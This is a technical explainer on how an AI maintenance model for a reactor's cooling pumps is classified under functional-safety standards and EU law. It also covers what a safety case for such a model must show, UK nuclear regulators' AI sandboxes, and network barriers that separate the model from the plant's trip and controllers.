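Suppose the model only feeds a read-only dashboard, which shows a vibration score for each pump and sends nothing to any other system. Engineers may find it easy to show that the dashboard cannot send a signal to the trip, but they also have to consider what people do after reading it. If staff use the scores only to study energy use, and service the pumps exactly as before, the dashboard belongs at level D. If technicians stop their weekly listening rounds because it shows no warnings, it affects how often cooling fails and belongs at level C. A display can even come within IEC 61508, the main functional-safety standard. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) includes decision-support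 tools among the systems to which the standard can apply, if their wrong results may affect safety.

A scheduler that determines when the pumps need servicing clearly falls under level C, because late repairs make the trip act more often and timely repairs make it act less often. The technical report's example of level C includes both effects.

Level C also includes AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The scheduler fits that description only if the reactor is safe enough without it. If the safety case relies on the scheduler to keep cooling failures down to one every ten years, its failure would be critical and Level C would understate its role. The plant would then have to treat the scheduler as a safety measure or stop relying on it in the calculation.

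The third version is a diagnostic inside the safety system. The trip's temperature sensor might gradually start to read low, which would delay the trip. A model compares the sensor with other temperatures in the reactor and alerts technicians when the readings no longer agree. This is level A2. If the model's output could also shut off the feed automatically, the level would be A1. According to the technical report, the assessment can also change with the diagnostic's importance, since some diagnostics are critical to the safety system and others contribute little.

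The last version can stop a pump that it expects to fail. Its level is C because it is part of ordinary control and its wrong commands create demands on the trip. It acts automatically, but it is not A1 because A1 is for AI inside the safety system, and stopping a cooling pump does nothing to make this reactor safe. A scheduler can also be C even if a planner approves every work order, because the letters depend little on how much freedom a model has. The same stop command could be A1 on a different machine. For example, if a pump carried a toxic liquid and the plant relied on the model to stop it at the first sign of a failing seal, stopping the pump would be a safety function.

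Even C may be too lenient for the model that can stop the reactor's cooling. HSE does not let a plant assume that an ordinary control system fails less than once in about eleven years, and that limit applies to this model too. If the risk estimate depends on the model stopping the last working pump less often than that, the plant can no longer treat the model as ordinary control. It would be simpler to have the pump controller block the stop command whenever the other pump is unavailable.

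### Can a model that schedules servicing ever be level D?

A rough calculation shows how a scheduler affects the trip. Suppose the running pump fails once a year and the standby fails to take over one time in ten. Cooling then fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Now add a model that wrongly flags each healthy pump in 5% of its monthly decisions, which makes about 1.2 false alarms a year for the two pumps. If each false alarm puts a pump out of service for three days, the reactor has no standby for about 1% of the year:

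cooling failures per year = 1 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.109.

False alarms alone therefore raise the demand rate on the trip by about 9%. If the model also prevents 60% of pump failures, the rate falls to about 0.044 per year, or one demand in 23 years. If the plant drops its weekly rounds, the rate could instead rise to roughly one in two years. These figures are invented, but any scheduler that is useful for these pumps will raise or lower the rate if staff follow it.

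On a literal reading, then, a model that decides when the reactor's cooling pumps need servicing cannot be level D. A narrower reading takes "impact on the safety function" to mean an effect on the trip's ability to shut off the feed when it has to. A scheduler with no connection to the trip does not affect that ability, and the trip still fails once in 200 demands, however many demands there are.

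Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, apply this classification to a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks into an enclosed room, one model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators see a map of predicted concentrations with confidence bounds. A separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic acts automatically when hydrogen reaches about 4% in air, the lowest concentration that can burn. The forecast is meant to help operators act earlier and avoid the shutdown, which is costly and disruptive.

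Flehmig and colleagues put the forecaster at level D because the shutdown is independent of it. They argue that faults in the components that check the AI could trigger unnecessary actions but could not compromise the system's safety. This is a good argument that the shutdown will still work, but it does not establish that the forecaster belongs at level D. The forecaster's purpose is to reduce the number of shutdowns, and the technical report gives a technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate" as its example of level C. The forecaster and the shutdown also use the same input data in this design, so a sensor that reads low could both make the forecast reassuring and delay the shutdown.

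At level C, the developers would have to show that the models belong to class I or II and find suitable additional requirements for any class II element. At level D they can use any class, although operators may rely on the forecast during a leak. The narrow reading would also exclude the only example given for level C, a change in demand rate, because such a change never alters what the safety function does when it acts. The broad reading seems closer to what the drafters intended.

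A plant can still make the scheduler's effect on the reactor small and predictable. It could impose conventional rules that the model cannot override:

- The model may bring a service forward but may not postpone it beyond a fixed date.
- Nobody opens one pump until the other has started and run properly.
- The fixed vibration alarm at 7 millimetres per second stays in place.
- The risk estimate includes a yearly allowance of days without a standby, and the model's work orders may not exceed it.
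- The estimate takes no credit for failures that the model prevents.

With these rules, a bad model should not push cooling failures above the rate in the risk estimate. Level C is still the more accurate label, because this depends on people following the rules for years under pressure to cut maintenance costs. Some engineers would call the arrangement "behaviour control" and claim level D, which is defensible if "no impact" means no harmful impact beyond what the plant has already allowed for. Level D clearly applies to pumps whose failure cannot place a demand on any safety function, such as one that supplies water for washing floors.

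Level C allows machine learning only if the model does not learn during operation and its developers can show that it belongs to class I or II. Simple statistical detectors work well on steadily running equipment, and they also have an advantage here because engineers can write down what a detector based on principal component analysis does and test it more completely than a deep network.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

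The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The third edition will add the technology classes to the standard. Under the draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, which the British standards body BSI released for comment, the standard applies to class I software algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope sentence does not mention class III, which suggests that those algorithms remain outside the standard.

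A note in the same draft allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class. This could mislead buyers, because a supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer for a class III neural network even though the rating would cover only the computer.

The draft scope of Part 3, which deals with software, is less clear than that of Part 1. BSI's version states that the standard applies to class I, then names classes II and III after a semicolon, with no verb to show whether it applies to them too. The final text may remove the discrepancy.

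The new edition also affects AI that has a smaller role in a safety system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) describes the additions to Part 1's scope as a clarification on artificial intelligence, human factors and security. According to IEC, Part 2 gains requirements for diagnostic functions, which would be relevant to the model that checks the trip's temperature sensor. Part 3 refers developers of diagnostic software to those requirements. IEC also lists new requirements in Part 3 for offline support tools, which could cover AI at levels B1 and B2. It lists a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems as well.

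For class II, nearly everything depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, a joint group from the ISO/IEC AI committee and IEC's functional-safety committee is writing it. The specification covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI tools for designing safety functions. The pump-stopping model and its conventional trip are an example of the second.

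Neither document was available as a finished standard at the start of December 2026. The final draft of IEC 61508-2 entered formal approval on 29 May 2026, according to DPS, Albania's standards body. Voting on Parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November, and IEC's entries still showed all three as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

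ISO/IEC TS 22440 is further behind. ISS, the Serbian standards body, lists *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples, as a committee draft whose voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October. The third edition of IEC 61508 could therefore come out before the specification it relies on for class II. For now, a supplier who claims that a class II model meets the third edition is relying on drafts.

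### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes extensive obligations on systems it classifies as high-risk. A maintenance model can be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or of critical infrastructure. The Act counts a component as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

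In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the purpose test. An AI system now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Systems intended solely to assist users, improve performance, make a service more efficient or automate work for convenience do not. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people.

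Maintenance software meant to save money may still meet the purpose test, because the Commission takes a broad view of safety functions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include detecting a need for maintenance, if harm could follow when nobody does it. Their example is an AI system that checks for wear in safety-related parts, or in parts whose failure may hurt people or damage property. A vibration model that a supplier sells to prevent dangerous cooling failures fits that example closely.

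The failure test depends on consequences, whatever the supplier intended. The draft counts missed faults, false alarms and gradual loss of accuracy as failures, but the danger has to be more than theoretical. One of its examples is AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that an AI fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that only sets heating times is not a safety component, because its faults lead to cold rooms or higher bills.

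The Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and it quotes the old definition. Its explanation of a safety function is very close to the new one, so the maintenance example should still hold. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final guidelines. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) note that the guidelines also create no new obligations.

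A model that serves as a safety component of a product is high-risk only if the product comes under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. A software add-on or remote service can qualify, so a pump manufacturer's cloud-based vibration monitor could be high-risk. A model that the plant's own engineers build from historian data is harder to describe as part of any product.

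The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the list for critical infrastructure as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Because chemical production is not on the list, a pump model that is a safety component in a waterworks can be high-risk, while an identical model at the chemical reactor could be high-risk only as part of a product.

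The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are published. Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the obligations only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Routine retraining of a pump model might not count, but replacing a statistical detector with a neural network probably would. Orrick gives a final compliance date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could include a city's waterworks.

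### Self-evolving components under the Machinery Regulation

Pumps are machinery, so the EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is the product law most likely to matter for a vibration model that comes with a pump. It generally applies from January 2027. Part A of its Annex I lists products that manufacturers must submit to an independent body. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

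A model that keeps learning from a machine's data and stops the machine to protect a worker clearly belongs on that list. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learned from data in the factory and no longer changes. That difference determines whether the model may operate at levels A1 to C under ISO/IEC TR 5469, and it may determine who has to assess the product under the Machinery Regulation.

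An advisory vibration model might not fall within the list. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act, requiring both a safety purpose and danger to people if the component fails, while either is enough under the AI Act. The Commission's draft confirms that the AI Act's definition is independent of those in product laws, so a supplier cannot assume that a model has the same status under both laws.

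The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, so fewer of the AI Act's obligations now apply to machinery. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI for machinery products will "only need to comply with sectoral safety" rules. An amendment in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's classification still matters for a pump manufacturer because it determines which systems those requirements will cover.

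### Where legal and engineering classes diverge

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "safety function". For a functional-safety engineer, flagging a worn bearing does not itself make the reactor safe, so the pump scheduler is outside every safety function, at level C. The Commission's draft treats flagging the bearing as a safety function if the wear could lead to harm. A supplier could therefore correctly describe the scheduler as "not part of a safety function" in its engineering documents and as a "safety component" in its legal file.

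Suppliers also have more influence over the legal classification than over the engineering level. If the supplier promises only lower maintenance costs in the instructions and sales material, the model has no safety function under the AI Act, and only the failure test can make it a safety component. The engineering level depends on how the plant uses the model. If the plant uses it to postpone repairs on the reactor's cooling pumps, the level is C, even if the supplier promised only lower costs.

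It is hard to predict how a court would apply the failure test to the reactor. A supplier could argue that a missed bearing fault endangers nobody, because the trip will shut off the feed. The gas-appliance example gives that argument some support, since the example depends on what the product's design allows an AI fault to cause. But the draft also defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and if missed faults make cooling fail more often, they raise the risk of a runaway even with a working trip. Better barriers may help a supplier with the failure test, but they make no difference to the purpose test if the supplier has already advertised the model as a way to prevent accidents.

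The engineering classification is sometimes stricter than the AI Act. A diagnostic inside the reactor's trip is level A2, where a class III model has no recognised route to acceptance. Yet it may not be high-risk under the Act if the plant's engineers build it for their own chemical process and it is not part of a product that needs independent assessment. The Act can be stricter at a waterworks, where a model that detects dangerous wear in a pump could be level D and still be high-risk, if the pump's failure would place no demand on an automatic safety function.

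The two systems also cover different kinds of harm. ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes damage to the environment in its definition of harm, while the AI Act's definition of a safety component refers to people and property. Engineers would have to consider a pump leak that could poison a river without hurting anyone or damaging property, even if the legal classification did not cover it. A plant therefore needs to make and record the two classifications separately, because a legal opinion that the pump model is not high-risk does not show that the model has no effect on the trip.

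## What must a safety case for a maintenance model show?

A safety case for the vibration model has to show that the reactor stays acceptably safe while the plant uses the model, including when the model is wrong. High accuracy alone cannot show this. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British safety consultancy Adelard considers it very unlikely that engineers can gain enough confidence in an AI component by itself. The case therefore has to cover the whole system around the model: the trip, the pump controllers, the maintenance staff and the rules they work under.

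### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a claim is a statement that a reviewer can find true or false, such as "cooling fails no more than 0.12 times a year". Evidence is something the reviewer can inspect, such as a test record, a wiring drawing or a log of pump failures. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to support a claim.

Gaps in a safety case are usually in the argument that links the evidence to the claims. Suppose the model found 95% of worn bearings in a supplier's test, and the plant uses this result to claim that its pumps will fail no more often than before. The result supports the claim only if the test bearings wore in the same way as those in pumps A and B, planners act on the notices, and technicians keep up their old checks. Once engineers write those conditions down as claims, someone has to find evidence for each.

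The top claim for the pumps is that using the model does not raise the risk of the reactor overheating above the accepted level. A reviewer needs that level as a number to test the claim. The figures used so far give 0.0005 runaways a year, without counting the operator's alarm. If the plant accepts up to 0.0006, cooling may fail up to 0.12 times a year (0.0006 divided by 0.005, the trip's chance of failing on demand).

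The model uses up some of that margin whenever a false alarm takes a pump out of service, because cooling then fails at a rate of once a year instead of 0.1 times. If u is the share of the year in which the model's work orders leave the reactor without a standby:

cooling failures per year = 0.1 × (1 − u) + 1 × u

This stays at or below 0.12 if u is no more than 2.2%, or about eight days a year. The plant can check that figure against its maintenance records.

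### From plant hazards to model tests

In 2021, engineers at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building the part of a safety case that deals with a machine-learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence that fits into a standard argument.

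Scoping starts from the hazard and determines which safety requirements apply to the model. For the pumps, missed faults place no requirement on the model as long as technicians keep their weekly listening rounds and the plant takes no credit for the faults the model catches. The remaining requirement is to limit false alarms, because they use up the eight days. Each one takes three days, so the plant can tolerate at most two a year.

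The developers then turn that limit into a requirement they can test. The model makes 24 decisions a year. At the 5% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, it would average 1.2 false alarms a year but raise more than two in roughly one year in nine. The developers could aim for a lower rate, or the plant could refuse to open a pump a third time until someone has confirmed the fault by other means. AMLAS also calls for robustness requirements, which here would mean that the false-alarm rate must hold at low flow, in winter and summer, and when the accelerometer's signal is noisy.

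At the data stage, developers show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They use separate data sets for training, for their own tests and for final verification. For bearings, that means putting all the recordings from one bearing in the same set. During learning, they record their choices and the reasons for them, such as why they preferred a simple statistical detector to a neural network.

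People who did not build the model should verify it, using data that the developers have not seen. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, they need 59 decisions on healthy pumps with no false alarms, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. At one decision per pump per month, two pumps would take about two and a half years to provide these. The testers can replay archived readings instead if the pumps were in the same service then, although successive months from one pump are not fully independent.

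Deployment evidence comes from running the model in the plant. For some months, engineers might hide the model's notices from the planners and compare them with what technicians find. This can reveal faults that offline tests would miss, such as a data historian that repeats the last good value whenever the connection drops. The model would then receive steady, healthy vibration readings for a pump it was no longer monitoring.

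AMLAS has developers return to an earlier stage when a later one fails, but it takes the plant's hazard analysis as its starting point. If that analysis overlooked a power supply that two pumps share, a developer could complete all six stages correctly without discovering the omission.

### A safety case for the pumps

Four claims support the top claim. The table lists each claim's short name, the evidence it needs, one finding that would defeat it, and the operating limit that follows from it.

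| Claim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it | Operating limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: the model cannot reach the trip | Network and wiring drawings; a test that tries to reach the trip from the model's computer | A technician's laptop that connects to both | No new connection to either system without a safety review |
| Requests: every request the model can send is safe | A list of permitted requests; a test of each one in every state of the plant | A permitted request that stops the only working pump | At most one request a day to swap pumps, and only if both are available |
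| Errors: the plant catches the model's errors or can tolerate them | A risk estimate that assumes the model misses every fault; records of the listening rounds | Records showing that technicians have stopped the rounds | No more than eight days a year without a standby because of the model; no postponed services |
| Tests: nobody relaxes a safety test without proof | A register of safety tests, with the reason and approval for every change | A trip test that the planning software delayed because the model rated the equipment healthy | The planning software cannot change the dates of safety tests |

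These claims are enough only if they cover every way the model could make overheating more likely. The isolation claim covers an intruder who gets into the model's computer, and the requests claim covers a wrong command. The errors claim covers missed faults and false alarms. It also covers an optimistic prediction of a bearing's life if the prediction delays a repair, while the tests claim covers one that delays a test. Injuries to technicians who open pumps are outside the top claim, so the plant has to deal with them separately.

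Adelard calls for a very careful demonstration of isolation, though this looks like the easiest claim to prove because engineers can test a network connection directly. An AI tool with no connection to a trip can still affect safety through the people who read its output, and for the pumps, the claims about errors and tests have to cover that. A connection may also have effects its owners don't expect, as happened at the Hatch nuclear plant.

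The requests claim does not depend on the model being right, because a wrong request causes no accident if every permitted request is safe in every state of the plant. Engineers also have to test sequences of requests, since a request that is safe once may be harmful when repeated. Adelard warns that a little noise can make an AI component's output swing back and forth on an otherwise steady signal. A model that swapped the pumps every few minutes would wear out their motors, so the table allows only one request a day.

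The errors claim needs the most attention in daily work because it depends on the listening rounds. If the plant stops the rounds and cooling fails once in two years, the estimate rises to 0.0025 runaways a year, about four times the accepted level. The fixed alarm at 7 millimetres per second gives less protection than it seems to, because it uses the same accelerometer as the model, and a loose one could give both false readings. A technician with a listening rod would still hear the bearing.

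Even a complete case would show only that the risk is tolerable. British law also requires operators to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so they must take further precautions unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Adelard points out that a random number generator could pass a test that checks only whether outputs are harmless. The plant therefore needs evidence that the model is worth using instead of simpler options, such as lowering the fixed alarm from 7 to 4 millimetres per second.

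### What reopens the case

Retraining, a new sensor and a changed process each undermine different evidence. Adelard expects almost any change to a model's training to require complete revalidation, because even the order of the training examples can alter the result. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on trials with nuclear operators, however, states that not every change needs complete revalidation and recommends a proportionate way of assessing the impact of each one.

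The two positions are compatible for the pumps. Suppose the developers retrain the model after technicians fit a new bearing to pump A. Any of the model's outputs may have changed, so the claim about errors is open again and testers have to repeat all their tests of the model. They should compare the new version with the original baseline as well as with the previous version, or a series of small changes could hide slow wear. Retraining does not alter the wiring or the controller's list of permitted requests, so the evidence for isolation and requests still stands.

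A new sensor affects more of the case. Suppose technicians replace the accelerometer on pump A with a wireless one and mount it further from the bearing, where it reads 3 when the old one would have read 4. The readings now make the pump look healthier to the model than it is. The fixed alarm is also late, because the new sensor will not read 7 until the old one would have read more than 9. The radio receiver is a new device on the network, so engineers have to check isolation again.

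A process change can defeat the top claim even if the vibration model is as accurate as before. Suppose a new recipe gives off so much heat that the reactor needs both pumps at once. The plant then has no standby, so every figure that assumed one is wrong, and losing either pump is a demand on the trip. If each pump fails once a year, the trip has to act about twice a year instead of once in ten years, and the estimated runaway rate rises to 0.01 a year.

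Much of the work of retraining therefore depends on what the plant's safety case relies on. If it relies mainly on wiring, controllers and fixed rules, engineers can retrain the model and repeat only the tests of the model itself. A case that relies on the model's accuracy comes into doubt as a whole with each new version.

### What UK nuclear regulators learned from mock cases

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators and companies work through a proposed use of a technology before anyone applies for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency ran one on AI in 2023, which they describe as the first in the nuclear industry worldwide. Their report is *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. Contributors included EDF Energy, Sellafield, Rolls-Royce and several universities. An industry forum paid Adelard to write the sandbox's mock safety cases.

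One of the two applications started as AI for targeted plant maintenance, but the group narrowed it to inspecting structures for defects, so the sandbox never examined a model that predicts pump failures. The other was a robot handling radioactive material in a sealed box. The participants chose four difficult topics for each application at an initial workshop, then studied each in detail. In Adelard's mock case, the system was acceptably safe if its requirements were adequate and it met them at the start and continued to meet them.

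The inspection example closely parallels the pump scheduler. Human inspectors found about 90% of defects. An AI system could recommend where they should look, or it could decide which items they need not inspect. If it missed a crack while advising, the inspectors would still have their usual chance of finding it, but they would have no chance if it had removed the item from their list. Letting the system decide what to skip would therefore require much stronger evidence than letting it recommend where to look, even if the model and its accuracy were the same.

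The participants did not think an AI component could be given a reliability figure at that time, and they feared that such figures would encourage the wrong behaviour. They advised operators to assume that the AI will fail wherever failure would have significant consequences. The pump case follows this advice by assuming that the model misses every fault. A test of 59 healthy decisions is still useful, but it covers only particular pumps under past conditions. The eight-day limit protects the reactor if those conditions change.

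ONR and the Environment Agency also recommend freezing the algorithm before use, starting with equipment that has no safety significance, and assuming that old training data are inadequate when a model moves to a new job. For the structures most important to safety, ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as the main argument. The group suspected that the industry had little established practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems in service, and it left this problem open.

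The second sandbox ended in March 2026 after seven months. It involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, according to ONR. The organisations included four nuclear operators, the Environment Agency, HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The participants used online workshops and one-day meetings to examine mock cases for two uses of computer vision, with the same three supporting claims as in 2023. They also attended an event about AMLAS.

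The first use was checking X-ray images of welds. One AI component would look for defects and another would decide which needed action. A radiographer would review every weld the AI flagged for action but only a sample of those it cleared. The target was to find 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence. To show this, the developers need a test in which the AI finds 29 out of 29 actionable defects, because a system that found only 90% would do so less than 5% of the time. A test that allows one miss needs 46 defects. Good welding produces few defects, and ONR identifies the shortage of examples as a problem.

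Reviewing a sample of cleared welds is a weak check on missed defects. If 20 of 1,000 welds are defective and the AI finds 18, it clears two bad welds. A radiographer who rechecks 5% of the cleared welds has about a one in ten chance of seeing at least one of them. The developers had also trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so their tests cannot show how many sound welds the AI would reject.

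The second use was identifying radioactive waste. In one version, a camera system estimates how runny sludge is as it falls, and a qualified person decides how far to fill the container. That project had not yet collected its training data. In another version, the AI picks out particular items and a separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, checks their radioactivity. The AI detected about 80% of the items, while the existing manual process had sent nothing to the wrong place, but the gamma detector makes the proposal plausible.

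ONR found no fundamental reason why either approach would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it had limited information and said that safety will depend on the detailed design. The report is not a formal regulatory position. Neither sandbox tested a finished safety case at a working plant, so they show that experts can construct such an argument but not that it would prevent accidents.

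The 2026 findings on suppliers apply to a purchased vibration model. A vendor may treat its training data as a trade secret, but the operator remains legally accountable for safety and needs the evidence. The contract for the pump model should therefore give the plant access to test results and advance notice of every update. ONR also wants operators to consider how staff will keep their skills. Technicians who rely on the model for years may lose the ability to recognise a failing bearing by ear, and the claim about errors depends on that ability.

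### Adelard's research and the joint principles

Adelard's two reports for ONR, both dated March 2026, come closest to dealing with a maintenance model. The *Characterisation* describes four levels of autonomy (information, advice, limited control and full autonomy) and treats predictive maintenance as advice. It also says an operator can justify an AI component by showing that failures are tolerable, that other parts of the system prevent harm, or that the AI removes larger risks than it introduces. The pump case uses only the first two justifications, because the third would require evidence of how many failures the model prevents.

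Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) puts maintenance predictions in the group with the least safety risk, provided there is a solid argument that the AI does not interfere with safety functions. The route map warns that frequent failures or false alarms from a non-safety system can stress other equipment and operators. This supports treating the pump model's false alarms as a safety matter, even though its output is only advice.

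Both reports list the same 11 areas for further research, including how to analyse hazards in systems with AI, how to manage changes over time, and how people can detect the AI's errors. The largest gap is in applications where failure of the AI would have significant consequences. According to ONR's summary of the research, researchers have not found suitable ways to assure safety and security in these cases. The summary adds that combining AI with other technologies can make many applications possible.

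The agreement between the sandboxes and the research reports is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Adelard wrote the mock cases for the 2023 sandbox and then both research reports, and ONR drew on Adelard's work in 2026. This overlap does give the work continuity.

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI that include some of the same ideas (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). The paper covers existing safety and security engineering, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management of the AI over its life, and documentation of its safety. It sorts AI uses by the significance of a failure and by the AI's autonomy. An advisory model for pumps with a spare would be low on both scales, but the same software would be high on at least one if it could stop the reactor's last working pump.

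The principles support the general structure of the pump case but do not settle any of its details. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance. An operator could follow every principle and still lack evidence for the eight-day limit. There is also little experience to draw on. In April 2024, ONR reported that nobody had used AI to deliver critical safety or security functions in Britain's civil nuclear industry, and two years later it still knew of only limited examples in operation.

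### Confirmation bias and paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that mattered. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

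Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that even careful people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommends that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also notes that little research has tested whether safety cases reduce accidents.

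The pump model is vulnerable to this bias. Suppose the plant drops its listening rounds and the true risk rises to 0.0025 runaways a year. The chance of ten years without a runaway would still be about 97.5%, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the claim is true. T2 Laboratories was on its 175th batch when its reactor exploded. An engineer who wanted to reassure a manager could cite years of safe operation in good faith.

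One answer to this criticism is to have independent reviewers challenge the safety case. British nuclear practice already expects evidence that the developers of a computer-based safety system did good work, and a thorough assessment by people independent of them. For the pumps, a reviewer from outside the maintenance department could spend a day trying to defeat each claim, starting with the laptop that connects to both systems. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do that job properly. A reviewer therefore needs the time to look for problems and the authority to stop the project.

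Supporters of safety cases have also changed how they write them. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, authors record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and either resolve each one or accept it openly. The third column of the pump table is a small version of this. Recording defeaters meets part of Leveson's objection, because someone has to look for evidence against the claims. But the authors still choose which doubts to write down, and the Nimrod team might never have listed the one that mattered.

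Putting a number on doubt can show which claim deserves the most work. If engineers are 95% sure of the isolation claim and assume the trip will fail whenever that claim is false, the trip's chance of failing on demand is 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.5%, roughly 11 times the original 0.5%. If false alarms have already raised cooling failures to 0.109 a year, the doubt must be below about one in 2,000 to keep the total within 0.0006 a year. Assuming certain failure is very pessimistic, since an overlooked connection would seldom disable the trip. But few engineers could justify that little doubt from drawings alone, so physical separation would help more here than a longer argument. Adelard's route map lists the effect of doubt on claims like these as a subject for more research.

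Haddon-Cave recommended short, readable safety cases written mainly by the people who operate the equipment. Language models now make it easy to produce long, unreadable ones with little input from those people. Adelard expects the nuclear industry to consider using language models to draft safety documents, and warns that they can produce text that is plausible but wrong. A plant could soon have a 300-page case for its vibration model that nobody on site has read. A one-page table with links to test records would be more useful to the shift supervisor, who has to know that the model is not allowed to postpone a service.

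A safety case that is correct when engineers sign it can be wrong a year later, and live monitoring addresses this separate weakness. The plant cannot monitor the top claim directly, because even a loss of cooling should happen only about once in ten years. It can count more frequent events, such as days without a standby, skipped listening rounds, and faults that technicians find before the model does. It can also set triggers for reopening the case. For example, if the running pump fails once a year on average, three or more failures in one year would happen by chance only about once in 12 years. After three failures in a year, the plant could reasonably suspend the model's work orders until engineers find the cause.

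## How do firebreaks keep a model's faults away from control and safety systems?

The safety case for the pumps claims that the vibration model cannot affect the trip. Engineers use firebreaks to ensure this, and a plant usually needs several because each one stops only some faults. The table below lists them in order from the reactor vessel outwards to the business network.

| Barrier | Example at the reactor | What it stops | What it lets through |
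|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical protection | A spring-loaded relief valve | Commands from any computer | A runaway too fast for the valve |
| Separate sensors and logic | The trip's own temperature sensor, logic and valve | A fault in the model or the pump controllers | A fault that both systems share, such as the same software error |
| Zones and conduits | A filter that lets the historian read from the pump controllers but not write to them | Messages that nobody has approved | A harmful message of an approved type |
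| Buffer network | A copy of the historian for the model to read | Direct contact between office computers and controllers | An intruder who takes over the buffer and finds an approved route onwards |
| Outward-only connections | The plant opens every connection itself | Attempts from outside to open a connection | Replies, which can carry harmful data |
| Data diode | A link with a transmitter on the plant side only | Every message travelling inwards | Wrong data travelling outwards |

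### How each barrier works

A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes a spring, so an intruder who controlled every computer at the plant could not hold it shut. The valve only helps if engineers have sized it for the worst runaway reaction, and the relief system in the Louisville explosion was too small. Relief valves also need inspection, so planning software that postpones an inspection can make a valve less reliable without being connected to it.

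Separate sensors and logic protect the trip from mistakes in ordinary control. If a programming error in the pump controllers stops both pumps, the trip can still shut off the feed.

Zones and conduits come from IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, with agencies from six other countries, published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which suggests using zones and conduits to draw clear trust boundaries around devices with similar security needs. The trip would be one zone, the pump controllers and control-room screens another, and the model a third.

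IEC 62443 also defines security levels 1 to 4 by the threat a zone should withstand, from accidental harm to an attack by a well-funded group of experts. These levels are easily confused with safety integrity levels (SILs), which do not measure resistance to attack. A trip can meet SIL 2 and still have almost no defence against an intruder.

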